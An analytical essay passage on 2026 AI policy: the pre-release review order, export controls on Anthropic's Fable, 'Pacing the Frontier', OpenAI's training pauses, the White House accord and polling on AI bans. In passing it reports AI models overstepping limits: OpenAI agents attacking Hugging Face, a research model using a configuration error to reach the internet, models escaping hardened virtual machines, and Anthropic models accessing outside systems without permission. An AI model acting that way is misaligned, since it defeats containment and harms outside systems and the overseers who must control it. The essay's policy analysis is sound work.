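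Burnham's government has also accepted the threat while refusing a severe remedy. In September 2026 it called the proposed ban the wrong approach, according to Stan. Two months later, Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A sceptic could point out that this principle places no burden on companies until someone turns it into rules. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) found that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. But Kyle had called loss of control catastrophic more than a year before the ban was proposed, and the government did not retract that warning in response to the proposal.

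## The White House order on reviewing new models, 2026

Pre-release review, in which a government examines a new AI model before its developer releases it, became American policy in 2026 because of concerns about misuse. Objections from some companies and their allies helped persuade President Trump to cancel the first version of the order hours before he was due to sign it. They would have had little reason to object if remedies for misuse left the industry alone.

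### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared it with the US government and some technology companies and financial institutions so they could repair their systems first. The fear was that criminals or hostile governments would use such a model against banks, hospitals and other essential services.

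The Trump administration disliked regulating AI. Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Yet within weeks of the announcement, the White House was considering a formal role for itself in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Officials who disliked regulation had accepted a danger that seemed to call for it. Solution aversion would have led them to doubt the danger, although they may have found it easier to accept because it concerned national security.

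Some people wanted much more than a voluntary check. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's for approving medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models before their release. Anyone who read the draft order that month could easily imagine it leading to stricter rules.

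### The draft and its cancellation

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe a leaked draft that mostly told the government to defend its own computer systems. In its section on new models, the National Security Agency would lead the setting of a classified threshold for hacking ability. A developer could ask whether a new model crossed the threshold and, if it did, give the government access for up to 90 days. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they could find and fix weaknesses. The whole process was voluntary, and the draft included a clause that nothing in the section authorized compulsory licensing.

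The White House called off the ceremony on 21 May, about three hours before it was due to start. Some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had called him that morning. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, Sacks had at first signalled that he could accept the draft, but then began to worry that the review would become compulsory in practice and that future administrations would abuse it. Several outlets reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump before the decision, but Pigman (2026) reports in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* that Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, denied this.

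Anthropic and OpenAI had said they favoured the voluntary system, while other companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

### What changed in the signed order

Trump signed an order on 2 June, twelve days after cancelling the first. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls its text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only two notable differences. The signed order cuts the government's access from 90 days to 30. It also gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role, whereas the draft went directly to the head of a standards institute in the same department.

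Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary and reports that he pushed for the licensing clause. But the May draft already contained both, so at most he defended them against officials who wanted mandatory review. Sean Cooksey of BGR concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

The shorter window was still a real concession. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If the government had reviewed every one at that rate, then

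models under review at once = 2 a month × months of review.

That gives six models with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window, and about one with the 14 days that some companies wanted.

Sacks called the change a "game changer" in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), because AI companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He added that the order was meant for models with a clear jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not for minor updates. His claim about delays holds only if a company can hand over a model while still preparing the launch. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer.

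WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes the order's revival to Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it couldn't put off an order forever, and Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days. In this account, the remedy changed and gained support without any change in opinions of the threat.

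### Doubt, cost and lobbying

None of the leading objectors publicly denied the cyber threat. Sacks came closest when he said on his podcast in May, according to Pigman, that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist". But he said this because Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public, and he called the concerns about these models legitimate.

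His reason soon weakened. In early June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes as the safeguarded version of the company's Mythos-class model.

Sacks also said that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build permanent new machinery in Washington. This resembles his earlier attack on Anthropic's motives, but here he accepted the threat while distrusting the people proposing the remedy. An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) was blunter, calling the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", though some later coverage attributes the phrase to Sacks himself. The speaker may well have thought the danger exaggerated, but could equally have thought that the companies had it under control.

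The fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing is an argument about cost, and it explains why people might fight a mild rule so hard. Suppose voluntary review would cost the industry 1, licensing would cost a further 20, and there is a 30% chance that the first leads to the second. The expected cost of the voluntary rule is

1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7,

and most of it comes from a policy that the draft expressly disclaimed. Someone who makes this calculation needs no doubts about Mythos to oppose the order.

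Trump's point about China also concerns a drawback of review, but it is weaker because reviewing a finished model delays its release without stopping work on the next. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that a company taking part would launch later than one that didn't, and that officials could favour some firms when choosing trusted partners. They thought the security justified these drawbacks, but said reasonable people could disagree.

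Some people also sincerely doubted the scale of the threat. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, wrote that Mythos "does not create existential risk" and that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was sloppy thinking. He still expected serious disruption, and wanted governments to go after criminal and state hackers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, made this accusation while granting that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. OpenAI nevertheless backed the order, so Altman's distrust of Anthropic's warning did not lead his company to reject the remedy.

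Lobbying explains the cancellation without solution aversion. A company that would lose three months of sales has a reason to oppose a review whatever its executives believe about hackers. Semafor's sources said that the campaign worked because it appealed to officials who already wanted faster AI development, including staff at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. The campaign therefore didn't have to lower anyone's estimate of the danger. Lobbying also fits what happened next, when a shorter window was enough to win over Sacks. Solution aversion could still have played a part in private.

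### The memorandum and the export letter

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on how national security agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to adopt the best models faster and from several suppliers. It also requires them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

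In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect these terms with a dispute earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Accounts of loss of control use similar language, but the memorandum combines this requirement with a policy of using AI more, and it places much of the burden on vendors. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the order and the memorandum together as a turn toward caution, whereas Horowitz sees mostly continuity with the Biden memorandum that this one replaced.

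The voluntary approach lasted ten days before the government imposed mandatory restrictions. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version restricted to vetted organizations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nextgov notes that the letter affected even the NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos.

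The government had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

Anthropic, which had warned about Mythos, was now playing down a danger from a related product, just as the remedy affected its own business. This looks more like solution aversion than anything Sacks said. But Anthropic gave reasons that others could check, such as its claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. It had also said at the launch that no safeguard was perfect. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

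On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the export controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Meanwhile, officials had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied but said this process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one.

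### How the system worked by late summer

In early August the White House finished the detailed framework that the June order had called for and showed it to leading AI companies, but declined to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the briefings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

| | May draft | Order of 2 June | Reported practice, August–September |
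|---|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with a model as close to launch as possible |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Formally voluntary |
| Models covered | Above a classified threshold for hacking ability | The same | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks |
| Text | Leaked | Public | Unpublished |

The request for launch-ready models undermines Sacks's claim that companies could comply without delay, because they would have little to do during the review except wait. The government would hold the model in a high-security environment during that time, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. That restriction could also help prevent loss of control, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. But the restriction would begin only when a company submitted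 a nearly finished model, and the attack happened during testing before that stage.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies still didn't know how to start the process, who would review their models or which models were covered. One source described the official definition as "you know what I mean".

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional, and it launched GPT-5.6 broadly only after the government approved it. The think tank also fears abuse, since a president could secretly favour a company in which his family had invested. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also describes a "de facto licensing regime".

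The description is largely fair for the companies concerned, since Anthropic needed a licence in June and OpenAI waited for approval. The claim that the export letter contradicted the June order is weaker. The clause in the order states only that its own section doesn't authorize licensing, and Commerce relied on export law, which it could have used without the order.

Sacks's prediction therefore came true in substance, but cancelling the order would not have prevented the outcome he predicted. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would make case-by-case demands through back channels, and that a crisis would lead to overreach. The events of June support their warning at least as well as they support Sacks's prediction.

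Smaller developers complained about being left out. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to Nolan's source, and smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would come to prefer models with the government's apparent approval. This is an odd position for a company to take towards a supposed burden. It suggests that review can be valuable to those who pass it, much as the critics of regulatory capture would expect. (The accord that AI companies signed with the White House at the end of September was voluntary as well.)

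### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch Fable off because it ran on servers the company controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch it off after publishing it, so if one as good at hacking as Mythos were about to appear, the surest remedy would be to stop its publication. That would hurt the developer far more than a 90-day wait.

Finding flaws before release matters more when the developer can't withdraw the model. Suppose a flaw in a model's safeguards causes one unit of damage a day and the developer discovers it after ten days. Withdrawing the model limits the total to 10 units. If the model is open and already on thousands of computers, the damage continues until potential victims have protected themselves. If that takes 200 days, the total is 200 units, so finding the flaw before release would prevent twenty times as much damage for the open model.

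The defences that Anthropic described for Fable also depend on the developer running the model. Anthropic monitored use, kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and aimed to shut down any that succeeded.

Yet the August framework covers only closed models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. If the aim is to stop misuse, this gets the priorities backwards, because the models that most worry Washington include open-weight releases from China's Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan describes as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

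Those Chinese models are also the best argument against restriction. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, since Chinese companies have little reason to seek the American government's favour. An American ban would give defenders extra time only until a foreign developer published an equivalent model. If that took three months and defenders needed six to repair their systems, the ban would protect them for half that time. After that, it would still prevent American developers from competing, even though an equivalent model was already available.

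The June shutdown provided another argument for open models, because a government letter or a company's decision can remove a hosted model overnight from everyone who relies on it. The national security memorandum says that no company should be able to disable a system the military needs, and it tells agencies to adapt open-source as well as commercial AI. A downloaded model meets that requirement better than a hosted one because nobody can take it back, though the same feature is considered a danger when criminals have the model.

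On balance, the evidence from 2026 favours a short review before publication over a ban. A 30-day review would catch some of the flaws that nobody could correct after publication, and it would only delay an open-weight company's releases, while a ban would end its business. The review would do nothing about Chinese releases. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but it wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override whenever the government uses that power, including on open-weight models.

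### How mild misuse remedies are

One part of the June order, a targeted control in the strict sense, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. AI companies lose nothing from this provision, and none of the reported objections concerned it.

The other remedies applied to the model regardless of who was using it, and Anthropic's statement suggests why. As the company understood it, the alleged way round Fable's safeguards was to ask the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. When a harmful request is almost the same as a useful one, a rule that reliably blocks harmful requests will also block many useful ones. Remedies for misuse are therefore likely to become less targeted as models become more capable, at least in cybersecurity.

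The delays were short. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited release. If a leading model stays competitive for about six months, 12 days is 7% of that time, 30 days is 17%, and the 90 days in the cancelled draft would have been half. But the Fable controls came without warning and removed a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That was a much harsher burden than SB 53's paperwork.

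None of these measures limited how large a model a company could train, so they remain milder than a pause or a ban. Still, the hypothesis rests on a false assumption, that warnings of misuse lead only to mild remedies. The Mythos warning led to a remedy that the industry found burdensome enough to fight, yet the remedy's leading opponents still accepted that the threat was real. Perhaps the evidence was too concrete to dismiss, since Mythos had found real flaws in software people were using.

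## Proposals to slow or ban frontier development in 2026

If solution aversion shapes opinion about AI, people should have found warnings about losing control of AI harder to believe in 2026, when open proposals for a slowdown began. The proposals came from AI companies' staff, state lawmakers, the White House, the British government and two members of Congress. The table lists them roughly by their burden on companies, from lightest to heaviest.

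| Proposal | Legal force | What it would require of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | None | Nothing now, but possibly a coordinated slowdown later |
| Britain's call for human control, November | None so far | Principles on oversight and disclosure |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight |
| State lawmakers' appeal, September | Voluntary | An immediate agreement on the pace of development |
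| Casar's narrower proposal, November | Would be law | No AI that builds better AI |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Would be law | No superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development |

### A request for the option to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

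Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Few people are more attached to the industry than these signatories, so the solution aversion hypothesis predicts that they would be among the first to doubt a loss-of-control account.

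Most of their colleagues did not sign. Thezvi quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Many people may not have heard of the statement by then, and others may not have wanted to sign anything about their employer. The low shares are therefore poor evidence of disbelief, but they mean the signatories can't speak for the whole workforce.

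The signatories also disagree about the remedy. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as viemccoy, is against stopping. Their colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause".

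The text can accommodate all of them because it is vague about both the danger and the remedy. thezvi considers this a strength, since people can sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI calls it soft-pedalling, pointing out that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of their test environments or machines that replace humanity. A signature therefore shows that someone takes loss of control seriously enough to prepare for it, but not how likely they think it is.

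The statement may have succeeded partly because it avoided provoking solution aversion. The organizers left out the words "pause" and "slowdown" and asked only for preparation, and a danger should be easier to acknowledge when the proposed remedy is milder. At most, though, the wording made Amodei and others more willing to sign a joint text. It can't have changed Amodei's mind about the danger, because he had been warning about AI for years.

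Most objections were to the remedy or the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the economic stakes, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to expectations about AI, and the fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. thezvi mentions critics who saw the statement as the first step towards international tyranny, and others who attributed it to profit-seeking or delusion. Only the charge of delusion disputes the danger, and it is also partly an attack on the signatories.

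### Why firms might want a rule that none would adopt alone

The signatories write that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating.

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 12. If both race or both slow down, they get 6 each. If only one races, it gets 10 and leaves 2 for the other. Suppose also that AI might cause a disaster, and that each firm's expected loss from this is 5 if both race, 4 if one does and 1 if neither does. Subtracting the losses gives these payoffs:

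| | Firm B races | Firm B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A races** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 6, B gets −2 |
| **Firm A slows down** | A gets −2, B gets 6 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −2 by slowing down. If B slows down, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by slowing down. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 5 by slowing down.

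If a rule penalizes racing by more than 3, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. Each firm gains 4 when both slow down, so both should welcome the rule unless the delay costs them more than that in lost sales. The firms also need someone to check that the other is complying, which is one reason the signatories want government involvement. Another is that rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust problems.

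In the table, racing is the better choice even with an expected loss of 5, so a firm that refuses to slow down alone may still fully believe in the danger. A firm that sees no danger gains nothing from a binding rule, because it gets 6 whether both firms race or both slow down, and any delay would make it worse off. A firm's support for such a rule is therefore some evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

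Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company withdrew this promise in February, citing what might happen if only one developer paused. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Both decisions are consistent with the same belief about the danger, although the first could be read as complacency and the second as alarm.

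A firm might also support a rule to protect its lead. The two firms in the example are equal, but a real slowdown would tend to preserve the existing ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. A leader whose rivals were catching up might want a slowdown without fearing AI at all. Andreessen made this bootlegger argument in 2023, and it can't be ruled out here. It doesn't explain as well why Meta employees signed, since Meta was not leading the race.

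The table also covers the objection about China. If firm B is in China and the rule binds only firm A, then A gets −2. This is a good argument against a slowdown only in America, but it doesn't apply to the international slowdown the signatories asked for. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to keep working together until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capability (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. But each firm in the example would gain 1 by breaking an agreement that had no penalty, so the lawmakers were relying on the companies' good faith or on the threat of legislation.

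### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, although the payoff table seems to imply that no firm will ever slow down alone. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a model in development that had taken no part in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

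According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research projects connected with Astra or hacking also remained paused until they could meet a stricter security standard.

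Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any development because of safety concerns. The company's policy had committed it to stopping if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop together after worrying test results, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

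In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had resumed training them by 23 October. OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this training offline and had its strongest models attack the new defences. Those models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape the hardened virtual machines (simulated computers) meant to contain them.

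A short pause is consistent with the payoff table. When both firms are racing and one slows down, its expected loss falls from 5 to 4, so it should be willing to give up anything less than 1 in sales. Slowing down permanently would cost it 4 in sales, but a two-week pause might cost very little. OpenAI also had more to lose than its rivals from another escape by its own models, since it would take most of the blame. The pauses show that a company will bear some cost to reduce a danger it acknowledges, but not that it would accept a long slowdown.

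The first pause also complicates the hypothesis's pairing of threats with remedies. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking is dangerous whether a criminal uses it or it acts on its own. OpenAI responded by stopping training, the remedy that, according to the hypothesis, audiences associate with loss of control.

In September OpenAI asked for legislation. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the country needs mandatory safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow down or stop. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Lehane also announced support for four more California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to endorse, and said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". OpenAI was explicitly claiming that evidence had changed its position on a remedy.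 But companies choose such explanations carefully, and a national law would also spare OpenAI from following many different state laws. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies at the frontier, which would include OpenAI and exempt its smaller competitors.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement could halt training, so it went further than California's SB 1047, which would have forbidden some releases, and SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

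The day after that post, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the report but doesn't give the executives' reasons. They may have doubted the warnings because acting on them would have delayed important work, which would be solution aversion in the people the hypothesis is about. They may also have weighed the warnings honestly and misjudged them, or believed them and decided to take the risk. Internal messages from that period would be much better evidence of their reasons than anything OpenAI has published since.

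### Voluntary commitments in Washington and London

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI of every kind. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

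1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

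The first layer covers biological, chemical and hacking risks, and companies are also supposed to keep their models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways. So the accord treats both misuse and loss of control as real problems. Mascellino connects this wording with incidents at the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments.

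The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies will have to spend money on these measures, but the accord does not limit what they train or when they release it.

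In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz attacked duties in SB 1047 that included outside audits, and the California legislature later dropped the audits from SB 53. In 2026 the largest developers publicly agreed to them. The absence of fines must have made that easier. But a company that expected no benefit from audits, or thought the danger imaginary, could have declined, although it might not have wanted to refuse the president.

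Basu reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. A year earlier Sacks had said that the doomers' story was wrong. His praise for the accord doesn't clearly show solution aversion, which would require that he had begun to accept the danger because the remedy had become painless. He didn't say he had changed his mind, and he may have welcomed a voluntary accord because it made a compulsory one less likely. If he did reconsider, the incidents of that summer would also have given him a good reason to do so.

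Burnham's call of 30 November for human control of AI places even fewer demands on companies for now. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September, so he and the committee disagree about how soon to legislate. He evidently put off the law without doubting the danger, since his warning about a tipping point was at least as strong as anything in "Pacing the Frontier".

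### The bill to ban superintelligence

An October 2025 appeal, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in." More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the newsletter appeared.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. For frontier developers, it is by far the most severe proposal in the table because it would stop the work their investors are paying for.

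Reason objected in its headline that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists, which is a criticism of how the bill defines its target. If models already on sale have some of the precursor traits, the law would do much more than its name suggests, and even a legislator terrified of superintelligence could vote against it for that reason.

In November Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), was a priority for the next Congress. OpenAI's stated position is close to his. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". But OpenAI is also trying to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision, and Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Lawmakers would have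 to decide how much human involvement makes self-improvement acceptable. Depending on how strict that requirement is, a ban could forbid the way these companies already work or have no effect on them.

The remedy proposed in Congress became harsher just as warnings about loss of control were reaching far more people. No prominent official is known to have accepted the danger before the bill and dismissed it afterwards, which would be the strongest evidence of solution aversion. Such a change would be easy to miss, because politicians who privately lost interest in the danger when Sanders took it up would have had no reason to announce it. Some Republicans may also have discounted the warning simply because it came from him.

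### What voters want

Opinion polls on slowing AI seem to contradict each other until one looks at the choices on offer. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
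| Required standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have stopped systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Sixty-three percent of voters chose it over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over required standards. So at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards, and for them it seems to be a second choice.

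Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% wanted a ban, compared with 38% when the alternative included safeguards. The wording of the ban was identical in both cases.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. On another question, 64% also said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is safe and controllable. Support for the pause was three times the 21% who chose a ban over standards, but almost the same as the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation. The 63% is the fairer comparison because the institute's summary mentions no milder policy that people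 had to give up to support the pause.

In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported a pause, so at least 37% supported both. Because respondents could approve of more than one policy, the results don't show which one they would choose.

Neither organization is neutral. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and put the word "prohibition" in the title of its results. The AI Policy Institute presents its findings as a case for binding oversight, the option that won every time in its survey. Both sponsors' numbers may still be accurate, but sponsors can influence a poll without dishonesty by choosing which alternatives to offer and which result to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute did publish its full wording and attached the strongest objection to most of the options, which makes its comparisons more informative.

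Responses to the survey's questions about control depended heavily on the format. When people could only agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Only 21% chose a temporary ban, which is a similar policy, over required standards. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and the agree-or-disagree statement mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives.

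In another question, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. The question would be ideal for studying solution aversion if it didn't combine these two claims. As it is, we can't tell how many would have called the risk serious if the remedy had been a ban on more powerful models. The pollsters could have tested this at almost no extra cost by showing each remedy to half the sample.

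Still, there is little sign here of the party divide that Campbell and Kay found on climate change. On the question about losing control, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed, and 77% of Republicans preferred required standards to no regulation. Whatever dislike Republican voters may have of regulating AI companies, most still say the danger is serious.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, avoids some of these problems by making people choose between complete proposals. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This 12-point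 gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on the other two features.

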